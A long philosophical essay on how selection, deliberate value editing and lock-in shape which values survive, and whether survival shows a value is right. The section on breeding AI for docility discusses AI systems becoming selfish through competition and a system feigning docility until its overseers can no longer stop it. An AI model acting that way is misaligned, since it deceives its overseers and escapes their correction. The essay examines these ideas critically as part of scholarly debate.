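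John Harris made the best-known objection to moral enhancement in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God made people able to stand "though free to fall", and Harris argues that this freedom matters more than the harm it allows. If a treatment made it impossible to do wrong, he argues, people would lose that freedom and there would be no virtue in doing right. He would rather improve people's reasoning and knowledge, including through education.

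Persson and Savulescu reply that some people are already so kind that they could hardly bring themselves to commit murder, and nobody thinks such people lack freedom. This is a good answer for treatments that only change how strongly people feel, since someone who feels more sympathy can still decide against acting on it. It is less convincing for a device that prevents wrong choices. Persson and Savulescu imagined such a device, the God Machine, which would alter people's intentions whenever they were about to do something terrible. They accept that this would take away some freedom but think it would be worth it.

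Harris also doubts that anyone could improve morality by adjusting emotions, because the same emotion can be right in one case and wrong in another. The drug experiments support him. Citalopram made people less willing to hurt a stranger for money, which most people would call an improvement. But it also made them less willing to sacrifice one person to save many, and moral philosophers disagree about whether that is better or worse. The raiders would have a different idea of improvement, and might give their sons a drug that made them less squeamish about the autumn killings.

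## What happens when values are edited faster than selection acts?

A drug like the one the raiders might give their sons would take effect within a single childhood. In the earlier example, selection took about 23,000 years to make a trait with a 1 per cent advantage nearly universal. Whether selection could still protect a population's old values depends on how often people edit them and how many fewer children people with edited values have.

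### Editing against selection

Suppose that people can remove their wish to help others, and that their children inherit the edit. In each generation, a fraction u of unedited people adopt it. Edited people have a fraction s fewer surviving children than unedited people, so their fitness is 1 − s, compared with 1 for everyone else. The share of the population that already has the edit is x.

1. The average fitness of the population is 1 − sx.
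2. By the standard rule for selection, the unedited share changes from 1 − x to (1 − x)/(1 − sx) in the next generation.
3. A fraction u of these people then adopt the edit, which leaves an unedited share of (1 − x)(1 − u)/(1 − sx).
4. This equals the original 1 − x when sx = u, so the edited share settles at u/s.

That balance exists only if u is smaller than s. If u is larger, 1 − u is less than 1 − sx for every x, so the unedited share shrinks every generation and the edit takes over.

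Suppose an edit reduces the number of children people have by 10 per cent. If 2 per cent of unedited people adopt it each generation, the edited share settles at 20 per cent. Selection then cuts that share to 18.4 per cent each generation, and new edits bring it back to 20. If 20 per cent of unedited people adopt it each generation, starting from a population where nobody has it, 82 per cent have the edit after ten generations and more than 99 per cent after 34.

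The same balance keeps harmful mutations rare, as discussed earlier for psychopathy, but people could deliberately edit their values thousands of times as often as a gene mutates. If 5 per cent of unedited people adopt an edit each year, the share still without it after n years is 0.95ⁿ, ignoring births and selection. That share falls to 1 per cent after about 90 years, which is fewer than four generations of 25 years. About 72 per cent of unedited people adopt the edit in one generation, so selection could stop a takeover only if edited people had over 72 per cent fewer surviving children than unedited people.

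An edit can therefore take over even if it removes something essential to survival. If unedited families in the village just replace themselves and edited families leave 10 per cent fewer children, a fully edited village of 200 shrinks to about 70 people in ten generations. Selection among the villagers can't reverse this, because they all have the edit.

Editing can also remove a harmful value that selection favours. Suppose the grain raids give raiders more children than peaceful villagers, but each year 5 per cent of the raiders decide to remove their wish to kill. The village would be almost entirely peaceful within a century.

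### Edits that children do not inherit, or that people undo

If an edit changes a person's brain but nothing that their children inherit, every child starts without it. If 72 per cent of each generation adopt it, 72 per cent of adults have it, however few children they leave. Selection can still act on an inherited reluctance to edit. If half the population is reluctant, and the rest all edit themselves and leave 10 per cent fewer children, the willing take about 21 generations, or more than 500 years, to fall to a tenth of the population, and the edit remains common during that time.

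People might also undo their edits. If 5 per cent of the unedited adopt an edit each year and 1 per cent of the edited reverse it, the share with the edit settles at about 83 per cent. But someone who has removed his pity may not want it back, for the same reason that Gandhi refused the pill. People would probably reverse edits that made them miserable more often than edits that made them callous.

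In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a safeguard he calls a safety pact. Before changing himself, a person gives people he trusts the power to reverse the change if they think he would not have approved of it beforehand. This resembles the promise Parfit's nobleman extracted from his wife, and it has the same limits. It works only if the friends keep their own values, and a raider could use it to have his friends restore his cruelty.

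### Who edits whom

The rate u depends on who makes the decision. When adults edit only themselves, they judge the change by the values they already have, and many may refuse. Parents who edit a child before birth judge the change by their own values, and the child doesn't yet have any values that would lead it to object. The parents might choose a child who resembles them, which would preserve their values, or one who will compete well, which might not. A ruler who controlled every birth could raise u to 100 per cent in one generation.

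C. S. Lewis worried about rulers of this kind in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines in an essay on the control of future values. Lewis argued that when people gain power over nature, some of them gain power over others, and earlier generations gain power over later ones. If one generation learned to shape human nature completely, a small group within it could decide what everyone after them would value. Lewis called this group the conditioners and described the outcome as "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions". Later generations might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have decided how people used them.

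Parents and teachers have always tried to shape children's values. Lewis thought the conditioners would differ from them by having far more power and by not considering themselves bound by the morality they taught. He compared earlier teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners to a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. He expected conditioners without a binding morality to act for their own pleasure.

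That last prediction seems too confident, since people who doubt that morality is objective can still care about strangers. Carlsmith finds much of the book philosophically sloppy and doesn't treat this prediction as essential to it. He takes the worry about power more seriously. Even if a whole generation chose democratically, he points out, the voters would be far fewer than the people who had to live with the result. He also notes that the builders of artificial minds can't avoid choosing, because there is no natural default to leave alone.

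Suppose the elders of the raiding village give every newborn a treatment that makes him love the raids. They don't need to persuade anyone, and no dissenters remain for selection to favour. A harmful value can spread this way even if nobody would have chosen it for himself.

### Competition returns

A ruler who makes the same edit to everyone's values removes the variation that selection depends on. When people choose different edits, they add variation, and selection then acts on the results.

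Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two ways this could go badly. Both involve uploads, which are minds run on computers from detailed scans of human brains. In the first, uploads hire specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and eventually their decisions. Those who insist on doing these things themselves lose business to more efficient rivals. The result may be a rich and intricate economy in which nobody is conscious. In the second, the workers remain conscious, but those who spend time on music, friendship or play lose to those who do only repetitive work.

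Uploads could make this happen quickly because they can copy themselves. Suppose full-time workers double in number every 30 days, and others spend a tenth of their time on music and so grow a tenth more slowly. The ratio of workers to musicians then multiplies by about 2.3 each year. Starting from equal numbers, the workers outnumber the musicians by a hundred to one after five and a half years. Bostrom observes that the musicians could survive without falling in number while controlling an ever smaller share of the world's resources.

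Kindness and cruelty would both be handicaps in such an economy if they never brought an advantage. An upload that spent a tenth of its time tormenting captives would fall behind as fast as the musicians. Competition of this kind therefore favours indifference over malice, but indifferent beings could still do great harm to anyone who was in their way or whose labour they could use.

Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a display of fitness, like a peacock's tail. Many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates to reproduce. They might also hire an auditor to inspect their minds and certify their abilities, which would take less effort than writing poetry to prove them. He presents both scenarios as possibilities rather than predictions, because they only have to be plausible to undermine the confidence that evolution will continue to produce things people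 value.

### A single power at the top

Bostrom considers two remedies. People could try to stop unwanted variants from arising, which lowers u in the editing model, or they could change the conditions so that those variants reproduce less, which raises s.

He thinks the first remedy would fail if used alone. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but minds also change by learning, growing up and combining abilities in new ways. To prevent these changes, a society would have to ban nearly every kind of experiment. The unwanted variants also exist already, since some people today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves.

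The second remedy could be to tax the most ruthless ways of living and subsidize the others. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, and selection would then act between countries. Bostrom concludes that the policy could last only under a singleton, his word for a world order whose single highest decision-making power can prevent uncontrolled competition. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced. He acknowledges that creating a singleton would increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime.

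Hanson doubts that a world government would end selection, because if it decided who may reproduce, selection would favour those who are good at winning its approval. In *On Evolved Values*, he predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. People now have a jumble of desires that produced children in the conditions where those desires evolved. He argues that a creature that aims directly at having descendants will work out more reliably how to have them when conditions vary and change.

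Hanson sees no way out except to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and it would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens. He also thinks that a society which clung to its old values while the universe changed would risk slowly decaying. He doesn't think the result is worth these drawbacks. In a note added later, he allows that there may be many stable outcomes, and that in some of them the creatures with the most descendants might also satisfy other values. He expects this to be hard to maintain.

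### Whether anyone chooses

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers. Nobody at the time could have coordinated a different outcome for the whole species.

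Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- **A world government** could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want.
- **Strong coordination** could do the same by agreement. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, shared out their fishing grounds by lot and policed the arrangement themselves.
- **A strong advantage for defenders** would let groups ignore their rivals. Before the age of long sea voyages, the Andaman Islanders could go on hunting and gathering because no farmers could reach them.

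If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three of these are absent, it is at least as likely as their all being absent. Someone who thinks each is 60 per cent likely to be absent, given that the previous ones are, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at no less than 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. Assadi offers no estimate. He argues only that people need very confident beliefs about the future to dismiss the possibility, and that seems right.

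He also answers the objection that modern societies plainly do make choices that put them at a disadvantage. They can do so because people today are far richer than subsistence requires, and because technology changes so fast that selection has little time to favor the institutions best suited to any one stage of it, but neither condition has to last. His definition doesn't imply that an unchosen future is bad, and a chosen future could be terrible if the people who chose it had a harmful value system.

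### The patient altruist

These arguments assume that kind beings act on their kindness during the competition. Assadi credits the main reply to Shulman, who made it in 2012, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who elaborated on it in 2013. They argued that a group that wants to help others can gather resources as efficiently as anyone else, then spend them on helping once its position is secure.

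The reply depends on altruists delaying their giving. If two people earn the same return on their wealth, but one gives away 1 per cent of it every year and the other saves it all, the giver's fortune after 500 years will be less than 1 per cent of the saver's. This is true whether the saver is a miser or a philanthropist who is waiting to give. Selection favours neither kind of saver over the other, just as it favoured neither the animal that ate from hunger nor the one that ate in order to reproduce. Christiano concluded that selection favours patience rather than selfishness.

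Shulman applied the argument to two civilisations that spread through space, one to create happy lives and the other only to expand. The first can send out probes at almost full speed, each with an instruction to begin creating happy lives once no more territory is within reach. He estimated that the instruction might slow the probes by a trillionth, which would leave them a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. The competition also ends eventually, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

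Until the race ends, though, the patient altruist helps others only when he gains by it, and if it never ends, he always behaves exactly like a miser. His descendants must also keep his values throughout the wait. If one lineage in a thousand loses them each generation, only 37 per cent of lineages still have them after 1,000 generations. Christiano acknowledged that humans can't reliably pass their values on to their children, but he expected this to be easier for machines that design their successors.

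A forum essay on continuing competition also points out that someone who insists that his successors share his values has to spend effort checking them, so he can't expand as recklessly as someone who is content for any successor to have power. That effort could be trivial, as Shulman's estimate suggests, or decisive, depending on how hard it is to verify another mind's values, which nobody knows yet.

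Patience also helps cruel values as much as kind ones. Another forum essay, written in reply to Christiano, points out that political and religious fanatics care about the distant future too, and may be readier to seize power. A patient raider could trade honestly with the next valley for centuries, then resume the killing once nobody could stop him. So if the patient-altruist reply is right, patience makes both kind and harmful values safer from competition, and the outcome depends on which values were common when the waiting began.

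### Goals that serve intelligence

A 2026 forum essay argues that competition would still favour some goals over others. It criticises the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The usual illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. According to the essay, such a machine is possible but would lose to rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake. As the machine learned more, it would have to keep working out what "paperclip" meant under its new understanding of the world, and rivals that didn't have to do this would outcompete it.

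Critics replied in the comments that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and agreed that some goals are more likely than others to emerge from competition. One commenter suggested that a single power might take control fairly easily and then face no rivals. The author answered that Rome and the British Empire dominated their worlds and still had to adapt or decline. But both empires had outside rivals and could control only part of the planet, so they are weak evidence about a power without those limits.

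The burden of translation is real, but the essay doesn't measure it, and a patient machine could put off most of the work until it had won. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that potential victims would be safe. The author says explicitly that love for humans does not follow from a love of intelligence. The argument does count against malice, because a wish to see outsiders suffer would be the same kind of burden as a wish for paperclips. But a machine that valued only intelligence might still take the village's land to build computers.

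### Breeding for docility

Selection can also produce gentle creatures when somebody else controls it. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and that competition would make AI systems selfish too. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three.

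The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the three conditions leave open who does the selecting. Dogs meet these conditions as fully as wolves do, but people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and have killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. When they wrote, people decided which AI systems to build, copy and release, so the philosophers thought dogs were a better comparison than wild animals.

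They add that domesticated AI systems would not necessarily be safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they copied themselves without human control and competed for resources. So they and Hendrycks disagree mostly about whether people will stay in control.

A clever system might pretend to be docile until its breeders could no longer stop it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system which deceives people to protect itself must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to an argument about gradual evolution but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a catastrophe in which the selfishness came from somewhere else.

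Breeders can also cause harm unintentionally, as poultry breeders can when they select the hens that individually lay the most eggs. A company that selected AI systems by profit alone might make the same mistake. If its rivals sold more by caring less about safety, the company would also face the pressure that Bostrom describes between countries. Control over reproduction makes gentle successors possible, but the breeder has to want them, measure the right thing and withstand competition from less careful rivals.

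### Locking a value in

Everything that could protect a good value from drift and competition could also protect a harmful one. Assadi lists several ways machines might preserve the values of the people who first gave them their goals. They could store complicated values exactly, with error correction to repair damage. They need not age or die, so no new generation would replace the old one and disagree with it. If their goals did change, someone could restore an earlier version.

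Bostrom considers how a singleton could keep control of distant colonies. It could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, and it could improve the checks on each new generation as technology advanced. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of abandoning the founding values, those values would more likely than not be gone after 69 generations. If improving checks halved that chance every generation, the total risk over all future time would be only about 2 per cent.

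That calculation is the same whatever the founding values are. The village elders could store the treatment that makes children love the raids, check every child for signs of pity, and correct any who showed it. If they also ruled the whole world, no kinder village could outgrow or conquer them. The elders would treat a raider's first doubts as an error and correct them before he could come to regret the killing.

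The two cases might still differ in practice. A kind ruler may hesitate to fix values permanently, since he might be wrong and later generations might know better, while a fanatic has no such doubts. Safeguards that let people change their minds would also let them abandon a harmful value, but would make a good one easier to lose.

A locked-in value could still end if the elders made a technical mistake, quarreled among themselves, or met someone from beyond their reach. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life. But a million years is about 40,000 generations, and at five deaths every autumn, the raiders would kill five million people before their government fell.

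## Does a value's survival show that it is right?

After a million years of the elders' treatment, every villager would raid with a clear conscience. Darwin imagined something similar in *The Descent of Man*. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees kill the drones, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

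Darwin's example qualifies his larger claim that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as a human's. He reasoned that social instincts are always present, whereas hunger soon passes and is hard to recall vividly, so an animal that could remember its past would feel dissatisfied after following a passing desire over a lasting one. The bee-people would have a conscience for this reason, but their duties would depend on their instincts, so a woman who spared her brother in a moment of fondness would feel remorse.

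Darwin was predicting what such people would believe. He didn't say that humans should copy them, and he was vague about whether they would be right. Later in the chapter he suggests the "general good" as the standard of morality, and defines it roughly as rearing as many healthy and vigorous individuals as conditions allow. If killing drones helps the hive to rear more bees, it meets that standard.

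The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe objected that such duties would reverse morality. Darwin answered that the bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick felt sure that "a superior bee" would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin replied that many human societies had limited their populations by killing infant girls, so he doubted that a superior bee would choose a milder way.

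Darwin didn't treat survival as proof that a custom is good, though. He wrote that customs completely opposed to human welfare had become all-powerful throughout the world. He repeated a report of a Thug, a robber who strangled travellers in India, who sincerely regretted having killed fewer people than his father. In a letter of 1874, quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project, he said that social animals have an obligation not to kill one another habitually, because they couldn't live in society otherwise, but that nobody would call this obligation moral. He then asked whether it wouldn't stay largely instinctive in a creature that had begun to judge its own conduct. He evidently thought that morality grew out of what a society needs, which is a weaker claim than that the two are the same.

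### Good as whatever lasts

Stefan Pernar makes the stronger claim. His paper on benevolence as a goal for AI has a section called "Good is what is Left", and in an online forum debate he wrote that "that is good which increases fitness". He compared ignoring evolution to stepping in front of a train. Some ideas help the people who believe them survive, and he thought compassion was one of the conditions for long-term survival. As evidence, he pointed out that Zoroaster, Buddha, Laozi and Jesus all taught it, although they lived far apart.

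One participant replied that compassion had evolved only once, in mammals. Another said that people everywhere would naturally have similar ideas, since they are all human. The second participant thought that wolves, dogs and perhaps some birds would be better evidence, because a rough sense of fairness may have evolved separately in them. That would support the claim that social life tends to produce something like morality, but not that it tends to produce kindness to outsiders, since wolves don't show such kindness to other packs.

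The deeper objection was about what "good" means. One participant wrote that if tiny self-copying machines destroyed all life on Earth, they would be fitter than everything they replaced, but he couldn't see what that had to do with goodness. Pernar had argued that people already accept evolution's standard, because they would not exist if their ancestors had violated it. Another participant answered that he was glad to exist but owed evolution no loyalty for it. That seems right, since a man may exist because of a forced marriage and still think forced marriage wrong.

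When asked for his premises, Pernar gave two: that existing is better than not existing, and that a rational being wants everyone to be able to follow its principles. Together, he said, they lead to the goal of continued existence for oneself and others. Only the second premise gives a reason to protect other people, and it has nothing to do with survival. A raider, for example, can want to exist without caring whether his victims could accept his principles.

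Pernar's view also faces a dilemma. Suppose that the raiders' values are as stable as any values can be.

1. If those values are therefore good, then killing five people every autumn is good, and a government that made the killing permanent would be better still.
2. If they are not good, then something other than survival decides which values are good.

Foot-binding lasted for most of a thousand years and ended without destroying China. It is a counterexample to one claim a defender could make, that no harmful value system lasts because every one destroys its holders in the end. Even if that claim were true, and good values and lasting values were the same ones, it wouldn't follow that they are good because they last.

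Kind values can also fail to last because other people are violent. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had an old law against killing. When two Māori tribes invaded in 1835, the Moriori held a council and decided to keep the law. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest, and by 1862 only about 100 were left. The invasion showed that the law was dangerous to keep when the neighbours didn't share it. It didn't show that the law was bad, as it would have if survival were the standard.

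A more modest view is that survival is evidence of a value's goodness, but this holds only if there is a separate reason to think that goodness helped the value to last. Suppose that half of all values are good and half are harmful, and that 60 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the harmful ones last a thousand years. A value that has lasted that long has a 60 per cent chance of being good. If raiding brings such large gains that the two survival rates are reversed, the chance falls to 40 per cent. Rachels' argument gives a reason to think that goodness helped rules against murder within a society to last, but nothing similar supports the raids.

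### Nature as an enemy

The biologist Thomas Huxley, who had defended Darwin's theory in public for decades, argued in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that society makes moral progress by fighting natural selection, the process that produced it. He thought that people who push competitors aside do better under selection, while morality requires people to help their competitors and aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". Huxley saw that this conflict was odd, since the moral sense must itself have come from nature.

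Williams thought Huxley was too mild in calling nature morally indifferent. Lightning is indifferent, he argued, but a rattlesnake has weapons precisely designed to produce a victim. He called natural selection grossly immoral in the way pacifists call war immoral, because of what it regularly produces, without supposing that anyone intended it. In one colony of ground squirrels, members of the same species killed about 8 per cent of the young. Houston's murder rate was then among the highest in America, yet Williams calculated that someone would have to watch ten residents for three centuries to be likely to see one murder.

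He doesn't think selection between groups is morally better than selection between individuals. It works through the extinction of the losing groups, so anyone who thought it was better would have to think that systematic genocide is better than random murder.

Williams answered Huxley's puzzle by arguing that selection is powerful but stupid. Creatures can later use the traits it produces for things those traits did not evolve to do. Hands that evolved for swinging through trees can turn doorknobs, and a mind that evolved for making deals and favouring relatives can come to care about strangers. He concluded that people should be suspicious of moral feelings that come from family life and group loyalty.

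His evidence is good reason to reject survival as a standard. But "natural, so probably wrong" is hardly a better guide to what is right than "natural, so right". Selection produced both lions that kill cubs and lionesses that nurse their sisters' cubs. People have to use moral judgements they already have to decide which to admire, and those judgements also have an evolutionary history.

### Luck or bad science

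Street (2006) starts from that history in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She uses "realism" to mean the view that some truths about what is good or right don't depend on anyone's attitudes. On this view, the raids would still be wrong even if everyone who ever lived approved of them.

Her first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. She thinks people inherit simple tendencies, such as feeling that a child's cry calls for a response, rather than finished moral opinions, and later reflect on those tendencies in words. If the tendencies had been very different, people's considered opinions would probably have been different too. For example, if people had evolved more like lions, mothers might not resent a male for killing their young.

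The realist then has to say how selection is related to the independent truths, and Street thinks both possible answers fail.

If there is no relation, selection has pushed people's values around as wind and tide push a boat bound for Bermuda, and those values could be right only by luck. There are a great many possible values, so most of people's moral beliefs are probably wrong.

Suppose instead that ancestors who grasped moral truths left more offspring because they grasped them. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Its rival is that parents who thought they should care for their children simply did care for them, and so had more surviving children. She prefers the rival for three reasons:

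- It needs no independent moral truths, so it assumes less.
- It is clearer. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn, but nobody can trip over a moral truth or be eaten by one.
- It explains more. People everywhere tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. This makes sense if the tendency helped relatives and likely partners. A realist who thinks outsiders matter equally can't explain the tendency by saying that it is true.

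Some realists defend tracking. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. *Scientific Unity in Street's Darwinian Dilemma* claims that realists have an advantage because they can explain both factual and moral beliefs by tracking, while their opponents need one explanation for beliefs about predators and another for beliefs about duty. A single explanation is better if it works in both cases. But Street has explained how noticing a predator keeps an animal alive, and realists still have to explain how noticing a duty helps the animal, apart from making it behave in a useful way.

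*Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, which defends Street, describes a broader objection from the philosopher Katia Vavova, who says the argument would lead to doubt about everything. Roughly, nobody can show that evolution pushed people away from the moral truth without assuming something about what that truth is. If we may assume nothing about morality, we can't tell that our values are mistaken, and if we applied the same rule to all our beliefs, we would have to give them all up. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have proved that our values are mistaken, but it doesn't explain why evolved values and independent truths should match, which was Street's original question.

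### Can reasoning correct what evolved?

Many realists think that reasoning can lead people towards the right values even when selection favours other ones. For example, people have noticed that they favour their own group, asked whether they had a good reason to, and changed their minds.

Street accepts that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but she denies that it gives them an independent way to tell which values are right. Someone who tests one value has to use others, and if selection distorted all of them, the values he tests with are distorted too. A raider might ask whether his wish to kill is brave, loyal and good for the village, and find that it is all three.

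Some realists look for values that selection didn't distort. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, report an argument of this kind by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. Evolution easily explains why people care most about themselves, and learning this should make them less confident that they are right to do so. The belief that everyone's welfare matters equally is harder to explain this way, so it may come from reasoning.

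This argument has two problems. Impartial concern may have a history in selection after all, for instance as a side effect of sympathy or of generosity towards possible partners. And a value isn't right just because selection fails to explain it, since selection doesn't explain a love of raids that bring nothing home and get men killed either. Street's sceptical opponents also can't use a value's origin to show that it is false. In an example that Dale and Saad adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, a man learns that he believes baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave him a pill. He has lost his reason for the belief, but it may still be true. Similarly, a raider who learned that his pleasure in killing came from an evolved hostility to outsiders would have less reason to trust it, but he would need a further argument to conclude that the raids were wrong.

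### Correct by its own lights

Street responds by giving up independent moral truths. She describes constructivism, the view that a person has a reason to do something if his judgement that he has one would survive testing all his values against one another and the facts. On this view, evolved values match moral truth because the truth depends on the values people start with. Dale and Saad compare such a morality with etiquette. Nobody worries that evolution has misled people about table manners, since different attitudes would have produced different manners.

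On this view, people can still be wrong. One raider might think that suffering is bad whoever feels it, but believe that the people in the next valley hardly feel pain. His other values would condemn the raids if he learned the facts, so he is mistaken now, even if nobody ever tells him. A second raider might know exactly what his victims feel and value their suffering. If he has thought this through as consistently as the child-eating aliens, and it fits with everything else he cares about, he is correct by his own standards.

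The victims have values too, and by those values the raids are terrible. Street accepts that pain can be bad, but argues that its badness depends partly on the attitude of the creature feeling it. The harm to the victims gives the second raider a reason to stop only if something he cares about connects him to them. The victims, and anyone who cares about them, have good reason to stop him. If constructivism is right, they don't have to tolerate the raids, but they can't say that he has overlooked a truth that binds him whatever he values.

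A realist can say that both raiders are mistaken and that a million years of agreement would make no difference. This fits what most people think about cruelty much better. But if careful thought reveals moral truth, it should have revealed it to the second raider. The realist must therefore say either that the raider reasoned badly somewhere or that a person can reason well and still miss the truth. The first answer requires an error that someone can identify, and the second makes it harder for the realist to be sure that he hasn't missed the truth himself.

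Finding the truth wouldn't necessarily end the raids either. In the forum debate, one of Pernar's critics pointed out that a mind could accept a proof that compassion is good and still want something else. If realism is true, the raider is wrong, but that doesn't make his value less stable.

### Progress or drift

People who think that their society has improved usually mention the end of legal slavery, rights for women, or less cruelty to animals. Darwin expected such improvement to continue as people learned to foresee the consequences of their actions, rejected harmful customs and extended their sympathy. In an 1871 letter to Darwin, the politician and writer John Morley called this process "Social Selection". He wrote that a community admires certain kinds of character and passes on its ideals through opinion, law and tradition instead of from father to son. A community that admires raiders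 can pass on that ideal in the same way.

A contributor to another forum debate doubted that moral change could be pure progress. He gave three sources of people's present values: intuitions from an evolutionary history full of accidents, upbringing that depends on which cultures and religions happened to succeed, and a philosophical tradition that hasn't moved steadily towards agreement. He used "drift" to mean change with no tendency to make values better, which is narrower than value drift in general. Someone replied that a mixture of progress and drift still improves things overall, unless the starting point is special. It might be special, because if a society's values are already nearly right, most random changes will make them worse, just as most random changes to a working clock make it run worse.

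Drift can also look like progress to the people at the end of it. Suppose a society answers ten yes-or-no moral questions, and each generation has a 10 per cent chance of reversing each answer, at random. On average, people *t* generations ago shared a fraction (1 + 0.8^*t*)/2 of their answers with people now. They agreed with the present on about 5.5 questions ten generations ago, about 7.6 three generations ago, and 9 one generation ago. The society has improved for ten generations in a row by present standards, but has got steadily worse by the standards of the people who lived ten generations ago. Growing agreement with present values is therefore no evidence of progress, because random change produces it too.

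The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer an explanation of real progress in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They think people evolved to respond flexibly to their surroundings. People become hostile to outsiders where disease, violence and scarcity make strangers dangerous, and can question their norms and extend moral concern to more people where life is safe. If this is right, concern for outsiders will grow with safety and shrink when threats return, whereas random drift wouldn't follow safety in this way. The explanation doesn't by itself show that concern for outsiders is better. Buchanan and Powell base that judgment on cases such as the abolition of slavery, where they expect readers to agree, though the second raider would not.

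Some other evidence that a value is right is weaker than it looks. If separate societies change in the same direction, the change probably isn't random, but selection or a shared human psychology could explain it as well as moral insight could. If people bear heavy losses for a new value, they aren't holding it for profit. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years. But a value that spread by chance could also lead to heavy losses. Nor is it enough that people are glad their values changed, since someone who had edited away his pity might be glad of that.

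The best evidence of whether a change in values is progress is why people changed. Suppose that the village gives up raiding. If it does so because the next valley has built a wall, its values may not have changed. If raiding goes out of fashion, it may come back. But suppose that some villagers spend a winter in the next valley and see people there taking in orphans, as they do at home. They ask why their own rule about caring for a dead man's children should not cover the children their raids orphan, find no answer that satisfies them, and stop raiding. They have corrected a mistake by a standard they already held, so a constructivist would call this progress, and a realist who thinks the raids were always wrong would agree. The constructivist and the realist would disagree about a village that reasoned just as carefully from crueller values and decided to raid twice a year.
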